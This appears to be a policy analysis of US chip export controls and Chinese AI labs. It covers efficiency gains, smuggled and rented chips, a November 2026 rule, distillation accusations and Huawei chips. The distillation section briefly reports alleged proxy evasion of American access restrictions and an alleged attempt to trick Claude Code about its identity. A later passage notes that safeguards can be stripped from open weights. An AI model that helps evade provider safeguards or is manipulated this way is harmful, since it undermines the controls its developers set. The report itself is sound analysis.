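| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

As the theory predicts, the compute-dependent techniques did badly in the smaller model and nearly matched the baseline in the larger one. But the combined gain from the other techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, although they are supposed to work equally well at any scale. Both models were tiny by current standards, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 in a full run. The experiments support the conclusion that a lab with little hardware can still improve its models, but they can't show how much such improvements would help a lab near the frontier.

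Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency gains depend much more on scale. They trained language models of up to 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results to larger ones. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the algorithms of 2023 were only about 20 times as efficient as those of 2012. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, they were 3,360 times as efficient. Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

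Between those two scales, each eightfold increase in compute roughly doubled the benefit of the new algorithms. If two labs, one with eight times the compute of the other, had both switched from the 2012 methods to the 2023 methods, the gap between them would have grown from eightfold to about seventeenfold, even though both had access to the same methods. This gap is measured by the compute the 2012 methods would have needed to match each lab's results.

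The extrapolation goes from small experiments to runs around a million times larger, and it includes no innovations after 2023. It also depends on how to classify mixture of experts, the technique that helped V3 most. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain at every scale, while Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at sevenfold or more and say it works best in very large runs. Neither group tested it. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, the most important technique in Chinese models brings the largest gains to developers with the most chips.

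Long lists of efficiency gains can also overstate the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time, multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Applied together, the same improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, because some of them solved the same problem.

### What efficiency can buy

Chinese models' strongest results are in price. In May 2026, Azhar and Petrovic compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and judged the two models comparable in some respects. Anthropic charged 11 times as much as DeepSeek for input and 28 times as much for output. Prices reflect profit margins as well as costs, but Chinese companies do not appear to be selling at a loss. Zhipu claimed a gross margin of 50% on GLM-5, and MiniMax reported about 70% on its business customers.

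For much ordinary work, a cheaper, slightly worse model is a good bargain. Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, found that Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.6 handled about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well". Ameya Kanitkar, its co-founder, told Osmonbekov that they did so at a fifth of the cost of American models, but that the American models were still better at the most complex tasks. This looks like one of Pilz and colleagues' practical ceilings, because once a model can do a task such as fixing a routine bug, a more capable model adds little.

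Efficiency also helps China serve a very large number of people. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western providers. Their Chinese translators pointed out that the government's count for March, 140 trillion a day, was less than half that rate. Even by the official count, China, with far fewer chips, was handling roughly as many tokens as those Western providers. But Azhar and Petrovic suppose that this takes half the country's AI compute, which would leave less for building better models. AI agents will make it harder to do both, because they use many more tokens for each task than chatbots do.

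A more efficient final training run does little to reduce the compute a lab needs for research. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu, like their American rivals, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If the final run takes a fifth of a lab's compute, making it four times as efficient frees only 15% of the total. More efficient methods also reduce the compute that some experiments need, but a lab still has to test promising ideas at a realistic size. For example, sparse attention, which DeepSeek built V3.2 on, needed almost twice as much compute as ordinary attention in Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model.

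## How much did Chinese labs rely on American chips and models?

Chinese labs relied heavily on American chips, and the US government says they relied on American models too. Much of this reliance was legal. It matters to all the Chinese arguments, because a lab that builds a strong model with American technology has not shown that it could do so without that technology. China's progress may mean that controls cannot work, or only that these controls let too much through.

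Company disclosures and public records document some of Chinese labs' reliance on American chips and models. Other claims about it come from governments that have not published their evidence, or from anonymous sources in news reports.

### Chips bought legally

Chip purchases are the best-documented part of Chinese labs' reliance on American technology. Nvidia could legally sell China both chips that DeepSeek relied on, the A100 until export rules barred it in 2022 and the H800 until they barred it in 2023. The H20 that followed has only about 15% of the H100's rated speed, so for roughly two years Chinese labs could legally import few chips suited to large training runs.

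That changed in January 2026, when the H200 became eligible for sale. BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100, which the United States had kept from China since 2022, can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The H200 has the same TPP. BIS (2026) set the ceilings for the new sales at a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which also made AMD's MI325X eligible.

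V3 was trained on legally bought chips, so it is a poor test of whether a ban on those chips would work. The purchases still give Chinese critics an argument about American politics. A control has to last for years to hold a country back, but Washington loosened its rules twice within about six months and has changed them with almost every shift in trade policy.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is much harder to measure. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s or a smaller number of newer chips. This is one firm's estimate from its own data, which is weaker evidence than a public record.

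Even so, uncounted chips on anything like this scale would undermine the case for Chinese efficiency. Azhar and Petrovic's estimate of the efficiency advantage falls to about twofold once it allows for recent progress in algorithms. If Chinese labs had twice as much compute as they counted, that advantage would disappear.

The largest publicly known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. Customs records analysed by Bloomberg show at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware going to its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The shipments included about 136,000 chips, 66 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*, a blog post hostile to the chipmaker, relays Bloomberg's figure and a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent Speedmatrix money, with the whole business as collateral. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten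 Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

The deliveries to Malaysia are documented, but allegations that Megaspeed evaded the controls and routed chips to Chinese companies remain unproven. US authorities are among those scrutinising the company. Megaspeed denies the allegations. In ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press report, it calls its business lawful and says no verifiable evidence supports the claims in the press. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases, and found insufficient evidence that the company's then chief executive had committed a crime.

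If the chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba used them over the internet, there may have been no smuggling at all.

### Chips rented abroad

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network did not fall under its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a foreign data centre could therefore serve customers even if shipping them the chips would have required a licence.

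The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The end of the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether they still did, until BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could not put restricted chips in its own Malaysian data centre, but it could rent the same chips from an operator with different owners. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current claims about the legality of some of these earlier deals contestable.

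The best sign of how much Chinese labs rented is the amount of cloud business disrupted when Washington moved to stop them. By early December 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled since the new rule. The Business Times quotes a rental price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips. At that price, $12.58 billion would rent about 200,000 B300s for a year, if all of the business was chip rental. Moonshot's reliance on foreign data centres is known only from anonymous sources, who say the company expects much longer gaps between major releases if it loses access to those centres.

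Rental complicates both sides' arguments. The controls did not cover a very large supply of compute for four years, and Chinese labs, however efficient, thought that supply was worth billions of dollars.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that now restricts such rentals. The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that offer remote access, though some news summaries say it treats the access itself as an export. Anyone, anywhere in the world, needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company covered by the rule. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

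Because the rule depends on who uses the chips as well as who owns them, it would cover an arrangement like the one reported in Johor, regardless of who owned Speedmatrix.

Computing power counts as significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 2,048 H800s, which have the same rated speed as H100s, so its TPP was 2.7 times the threshold.

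The limit does far more to stop Chinese labs from training their next flagship abroad than to stop them from training another V3. With 757 H100s, just under the limit, a lab could repeat V3's final training run in about five months instead of eight weeks. Kimi K3's training used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the same 757 chips between 14 and 31 months at the per-chip speed DeepSeek achieved.

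BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system, to prevent companies from splitting a large cluster into small ones. Sites with no such links appear to have separate limits. A lab would struggle to train one large model across these separate sites, because the chips training a model must constantly exchange results, but it could serve users from many small sites quite easily. SemiAnalysis expects a similar division, according to AIAIAI.FYI, with Chinese labs training at home and running inference overseas.

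The requirement still applies after the chips are first sold, so an operator that bought them for permitted customers needs a licence to turn them over later to Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) describes an exemption for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the operator reports it.

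The rule aims to prevent smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt.

Much depends on what "know" means. Megaspeed's history suggests how hard it can be to trace a data centre's connections. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 its shares went to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and by November they belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. A seller has to find out who will use the chips as well as who is buying them, and there may be several contracts between the seller and the user.

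### Answers from American models

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Answers that show the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful. The developer avoids much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning and the cost of paying experts to write examples. If the stronger model is American, the new model relies partly on the American lab's training compute, even though distillation doesn't require any chips to cross a border.

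OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled the two American labs' models on a large scale. The White House made the accusation official in April. Its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

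The most detailed accusation came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly got around American geographic restrictions through proxies known as "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and used software that switched to another route if one was blocked.

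The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product. They published no logs or samples to support these allegations.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. Those two also came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this distillation ended. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. But then most of the list has no bearing on the original V3, whose $5.6 million training cost they call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

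Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. At $60 per million, the price of o1's preview version, they would have cost $600,000. Distilled answers may still have had a large effect, because developers use them mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good data can greatly improve a model. Distillation is therefore a plausible reason for some Chinese models' strong reasoning and programming, but it does not explain how DeepSeek kept weakened chips busy or shrank its cache. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work goes well beyond the evidence they published.

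DeepSeek had addressed the charge a year earlier in its peer-reviewed account of R1 in *Nature*. The company said it had trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included output from OpenAI's models, although some of the web pages contained answers generated by those models. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

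A month before the agencies' accusation, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, argued that the United States condemns Chinese AI while leaving American companies free to use, adapt and distil Chinese open models. The editorial gave no example of an American lab doing this. The comparison is also weak, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, whereas the American companies forbid rivals to train on their models' answers.

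OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder. One anonymous source told The Business Times that their increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason Z.AI's next flagship model was late. The article does not describe the safeguards, but the agencies' recommendations suggest what they might involve. A company can look for new accounts that immediately hit maximum usage, or subscriptions that generate far more traffic than one person could. It can subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers, so that they unknowingly pay for poor training data. It can also share its findings with other developers and cloud providers, since a campaign spread across several of them may look harmless to each.

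If the source is right about Z.AI, the company had needed American models. That would count against the substitution claim, because an efficient lab that needs a stronger model's answers still needs someone to train that model.

### Can a control that always leaks still work?

A leak is evidence of weak enforcement, not that compute is unnecessary. The more American compute Chinese labs used, the weaker the evidence their models provide about what algorithms can achieve alone. But a critic of the controls can still argue that Washington will never stop the leaks, without making any claim about algorithms. Xinmin's remark about the flow of hardware came close to this argument. Chinese officials rarely make it, perhaps because it fits badly with their talk of self-reliance.

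Washington's slow responses support the critics. The H800 loophole stayed open for a year. Chip rental stayed legal for four years after the first chip controls, even though it rested on an opinion that BIS wrote. The security agencies published their advice on distillation 20 months after R1. Effective compute may grow more than tenfold in a year, so a rule that late misses at least one generation of models.

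However, leaks have to be very large to offset a control. If uncounted chips doubled China's total compute, an eightfold American advantage would still be fourfold. Smuggled and rented chips are also worse for a lab than chips it can buy openly, because smugglers charge for their risk and a lab that rents abroad can lose its cluster at 90 days' notice.

The American government has a fair chance of restricting the rental of computing power if it keeps trying, because large data centres are few and easy to find. Distillation will probably be harder to stop, because American companies want to sell their models' answers to as many people as possible, and any customer may pass those answers on to a rival.

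## Does a shortage of compute still hold Chinese labs back?

A shortage of compute still holds Chinese labs back, mainly when they train new models. Their leaders have complained about it since 2024. In November 2026 Tencent and Z.AI faced delays to their next models, and DeepSeek limited free use of its chatbot because it lacked computing power. Serving existing models is easier because Chinese-made chips handle that work fairly well. But DeepSeek's limits show that a popular service can also run short of compute.

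### What DeepSeek's founder says

In July 2024 an interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. He replied, in ChinaTalk's translation, that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek was not looking for investors at the time, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and learning less from their data doubled it again. DeepSeek had already published its compressed attention cache by then, and Liang said the company was working to close the gap. If his estimate was right, 21 months of export controls had not yet made Chinese labs more efficient than their rivals.

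Liang's later remarks come from a leak. In 2026 DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and Liang spent about four hours answering their questions. Minutes and a transcript were circulating by July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported on them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. But *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused its next round of fundraising and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. The documents therefore probably record a real meeting, though perhaps not accurately.

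According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. He blamed the shortage on both the American restrictions and lower investment in China. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H800), about one-twentieth of what leading American labs had. Most had arrived in the previous two months.

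Accounts of the meeting differ on how far behind this left DeepSeek. The minutes that Zhang saw give 12 to 18 months, and another account gives two years. DeepSeek hoped to cut the lag to three to six months, which the company had already estimated it to be that spring, according to Azhar and Petrovic.

Both of the longer figures are close to the lag that the compute shortage alone would produce. By the earlier formula for converting a compute ratio into time, a lab with a twentieth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 15 months behind if the leader's effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year, and 26 months behind if it grows fourfold. Liang's figures are therefore consistent with DeepSeek being no more efficient than its American rivals. It probably is somewhat more efficient, though, because most of its chips arrived too late to train the models it had already released.

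According to the minutes, Liang said that the largest AI models use about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as China's most advanced ones, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all its new money on compute. The second claim looks exaggerated. Training 800 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, would take about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the training speed and GPU rental price DeepSeek reported for V3, the final run would cost about $260 million, less than 4% of the money raised. The claim makes sense only if Liang was also counting the cost of buying a much larger cluster or doing a great deal of research, or was assuming far more training text.

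Time is a bigger obstacle than the price. The same run would occupy 20,000 chips for about nine months, during which DeepSeek could do nothing else with them.

In the transcript, Liang also described constraints other than compute. He told investors that his company lagged in high-quality labelled data, which people with specialist knowledge have to produce, and that "the bottleneck is time", according to The Low Down. Foreign labs had started earlier, while Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He expected them to solve most of the problem within a year, and said that neither money nor chips could speed this up. He also said that research into continual learning, meaning models that keep learning after training, needs very few chips. That research is held back by the lack of a working method, which no lab anywhere has found.

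Liang had an obvious interest in saying chips were scarce in 2026, since he was talking to people whose money would buy them. DeepSeek may also have more chips than it says. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cited a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek could use more than 50,000 H-series chips, though it publicly admitted to 10,000 of the older A100s. If Patel was right, the 20,000 in the minutes is much too low. But DeepSeek has made the same complaint in its research papers. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, it said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. DeepSeek proposed using more, and V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3.

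### The delays of November 2026

Washington announced its rule on foreign data centres on 16 November 2026, two days before Tencent reported its quarterly results and three days before Alibaba did. Executives at both companies therefore had to tell investors immediately what they expected to lose.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the next model in the company's Hunyuan series would take longer to train. The rule "sets everyone back in China", he told analysts, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. He gave no new date. The delay interrupts a regular release schedule, according to the Chinese technology blog 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. Tencent rebuilt its AI infrastructure in February and then released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months, most recently Hy4 on 4 November. Investors had expected Hy5 around the new year.

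Tencent was also pulling out of some contracts for compute it had already paid for. Lau said the supply of advanced compute abroad had shrunk whether Tencent rented it or built its own, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

Lau's admission is better evidence than Liang's because the president of a listed company normally wants to reassure shareholders. Tencent's executives did so where they could. Lau said that Chinese suppliers should be able to cover inference, and James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, saw no impact on the cloud business.

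Tencent's accounts are further evidence of this. Its third-quarter capital spending rose 527% from a year earlier, to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion). Between the end of June and the end of September, it went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan, a change 卫夕指北 attributes mainly to advance payments for compute. Lau believes that training and inference efficiency is doubling every year, but Tencent is still borrowing to get more chips.

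Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53% in the third quarter, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said growth would slow to between 30% and 45% next year. He also said that the rule would affect next year's products and services, and that the supply chain was uncertain. Caixin reported that Alibaba might lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, and 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that the company might cut its overall investment plan.

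It is hard to say how much of this is due to the rule. Caixin says Alibaba cut its growth forecast because of the chip controls, but Yicai's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) says the target "remains" 30% to 45%, which suggests that Alibaba had set it earlier. A cloud business that expects to grow by at least 30% is also still getting plenty of chips.

The evidence on smaller labs comes from anonymous sources. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but American safeguards against distillation delayed it. According to one source in a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

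On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. It said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If true, this is a good example of better algorithms making up for missing hardware, since the model would need only a third or a quarter of the memory. But Z.AI is still trying to train GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, so it evidently expects size to help too.

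Moonshot relies on compute outside China. It normally leaves about six months between major releases, and expects a gap of at least a year if it loses all its foreign compute. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) calculates that this would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027. It also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. K3 is the strongest Chinese evidence that the controls have failed, but if the report is right, Moonshot did so well partly because the controls had not reached the chips it was using.

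### Why DeepSeek limited its free users

DeepSeek's shortage has a different cause. On 16 November, users of its free app and website found that they could no longer continue old conversations or enter more than about 40,000 characters of text. Some reached a daily limit in less than two hours. DeepSeek blamed "insufficient computing power" in notices in the app, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business newspaper, called the November limits the first on free use since the company began, though DeepSeek had also restricted free users in May, mainly to stop people from exploiting the free service with automated programs.

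The new American rule can't have caused them, because Washington announced it the same day. Demand is a better explanation. Yicai's longer report in Chinese says that developers using OpenRouter put 15.8 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in one week of September and 59.2 trillion in the week to 15 November, the most of any model in the world. DeepSeek has also had at least five partial outages or other faults since October, including a five-hour one on 15 October.

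Rough arithmetic suggests that DeepSeek's capacity was tight by mid-November. In the summer, Cunningham estimated that the Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly had could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller Flash model. He estimated demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion. By mid-November, OpenRouter alone was sending V4.1 Flash 8.5 trillion tokens a day, or half to three quarters of the estimated capacity. That excludes customers who buy from DeepSeek directly and people who use the free app. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips and had probably bought more Huawei chips by then, but it needs some of its chips for research.

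This shortage is partly a result of success, since any company whose traffic nearly quadruples in two months may run out of servers. American companies ration their services too. DeepSeek also chose to limit free users rather than charge them, although some said they would gladly pay. The case still weakens the substitution claim, because DeepSeek's models are among the cheapest in the world to run, and their low cost helped attract more use than the company's hardware could support.

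### How good are Chinese-made chips?

If Chinese companies could make enough good chips, the controls would stop mattering however much compute AI needs, but they make far too few. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

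EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports an estimate that the United States provides about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. A researcher interviewed for the same Bloomberg programme thought that China's share came in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips and smuggled chips. On those figures, Chinese-made chips account for only about 3% of the world's AI compute. The estimate of smuggling is very uncertain, and the figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

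How good the chips are depends on the job. Cunningham compared Nvidia's GB300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the Huawei chip closest to it in memory.

| What the chip is doing | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | about 2 |
| Raw calculation | about 5 |
| Serving users | about 3 |
| Training a large model | 8 to 10 |

A chip serving users has to read the model's parameters and cache from memory for every new token. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so slow arithmetic is less of a disadvantage than the chip's specifications suggest. Training needs far more arithmetic and more communication between chips, so slow links and breakdowns add to the disadvantage.

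Liang's comparison falls between the figures for inference and training. He reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, the generation after the H-series. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for training. According to the minutes, Huawei's 950 SuperPod is comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, but that compares whole systems, and Huawei can put more chips into each one.

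Liang said that Huawei's main constraint was production capacity, not the technology or the software. He expected most of the remaining software problems to disappear within a year, and said DeepSeek's own programming language already limited the performance loss on Ascend to 1% or 2%. At Huawei's conference in September, Xu Zhijun said much the same about production. This complaint, shared by buyer and seller, is more specific than a general appeal for money.

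Chinese chips can now handle inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Tencent's Mitchell said that the company could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent also has compute to spare, and its revenue from renting out chips grew by more than 30% in one quarter. 卫夕指北 thinks one reason is that Tencent's models have become much cheaper to run. For inference, the substitution claim has good support, because better algorithms let weaker chips do work that used to need Nvidia's.

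Training on Chinese chips is also possible, but the results so far are more modest. In June 2026 Meituan announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. That works out to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as V4-Pro.

Meituan did not name the chip but said that each one had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and points to the Ascend 910B or something like it. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days and judges Meituan's account technically plausible. But the company has not published how long training took or how often the chips failed, so outsiders cannot tell how efficient the run was. In independent tests, LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which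 is well behind the leading models.

Training a second Kimi K3 this way would be harder. Cunningham assumes that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan and estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, or 33 to 146 depending on how well they ran. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in five days. The final training run may also use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. Cunningham concludes that a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips for much of a year, which is several times DeepSeek's reported allocation. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

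Other Chinese companies add to the supply, with Cambricon alone shipping an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025. A lab cannot easily train one model on chips from several makers, because the chips use different software and interconnects. But it can run experiments and inference on the other chips and save its Huawei chips for the main training run.

Alibaba will provide the first large test of a domestic alternative to Huawei's chips. Wu said Alibaba was training the next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and that most of its new AI chips would come from T-Head after 2027. He was less clear about what the chips can do now. Ganglani quotes him as saying they can already support the training of very large models, while Yicai reports that he expects this by the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so he has an incentive to praise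 its chips.

### How many months behind?

A gap in months is easier to picture than a gap in chips, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured. The usual method is to find the first American model that scored as high as a given Chinese model on some set of tests, then count the time between their release dates. If a Chinese model released in July scores 150 and an American model first reached 150 the previous November, the Chinese model is eight months behind.

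Another method uses the distance between the scores today:

gap in years = (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ leader's yearly gain

If the best American model scores 160, the best Chinese model scores 150, and the best American score rises by 15 points a year, the Chinese model is 10 ÷ 15 of a year behind, or eight months. If the American score rises by 30 points a year instead, the same ten points amount to only four months. The gap in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

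| Who made the estimate | When | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | spring 2026 | 8 months |
| Liang, according to the leaked accounts | summer 2026 | 12 to 18 months, or two years |
| Dan Wang | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Epoch AI combined many tests into a single index and compared the best Chinese and American models over time. The figures from DeepSeek and CAISI cover only DeepSeek's models. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in showing that its controls work, and DeepSeek was promoting its product. Even so, their estimates differ by only a few months.

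Liang's estimate is the outlier, which may be partly due to his audience and the comparison he had in mind. The other estimates mostly use published models and tests, while the minutes refer to models with 800 billion active parameters, far more than any model a Chinese lab has released. Someone who judges by the size of the models American labs can train will see a larger gap than someone who judges by test scores. Benchmark gaming and distillation may also inflate Chinese models' test scores.

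Kimi K3's third place on a general index of ability in July 2026 is the best evidence that the gap is small. Zhang's Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026) cites an Axios report that American companies increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheaper and "just about as good". *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, describes Chinese labs as creeping ever closer to their American rivals. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open models with closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and reported that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models on another general index.

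A defender of the controls can accept all of this, because a lab can be short of chips and still be only a few months behind. The shortage may instead lead it to release new models less often. Suppose each of a lab's models is four months behind the leaders when it comes out. With a new model every six months, the lab falls ten months behind before the next release and is seven months behind on average. With a new model every 12 months, it falls 16 months behind, and the average is ten. If the interval between Moonshot's releases really doubles from six months to 12, its average gap would grow by three months even if every release were as good as K3.

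Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects this kind of pressure to increase, according to EconoTimes, because American companies will adopt more powerful Nvidia chips over the next two years and she doubts that Chinese chips can train the most advanced models. She thinks that labs such as Z.AI and Moonshot, which have no other business, will suffer most, and that DeepSeek may do better because it has worked on efficiency and on Huawei's chips for longer. Companies are waiting to see how soon Chinese firms can release models trained on Chinese chips and how those models compare with ones trained on Nvidia's, and the next Qwen should provide the first clear evidence.

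## Do open-weight models defeat compute thresholds?

Releasing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from compute thresholds, because the legal duties fall on whoever trains a large model. But open release limits what a threshold can achieve. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without training anything, strip out its safeguards for very little money, and keep it if the law changes. Thresholds also have a weakness unrelated to open release, because an efficient lab can train a strong model with less compute than the law specifies.

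Chinese officials and commentators have said very little specifically about compute thresholds. Chen Jing told Gao and Huang that open source is irreversible, and the South China Morning Post called it unstoppable, but both were responding to American threats against Chinese models. The most direct Chinese statement on thresholds is a draft export control list from October 2026, in which Beijing proposes its own compute threshold.

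### The thresholds and their status

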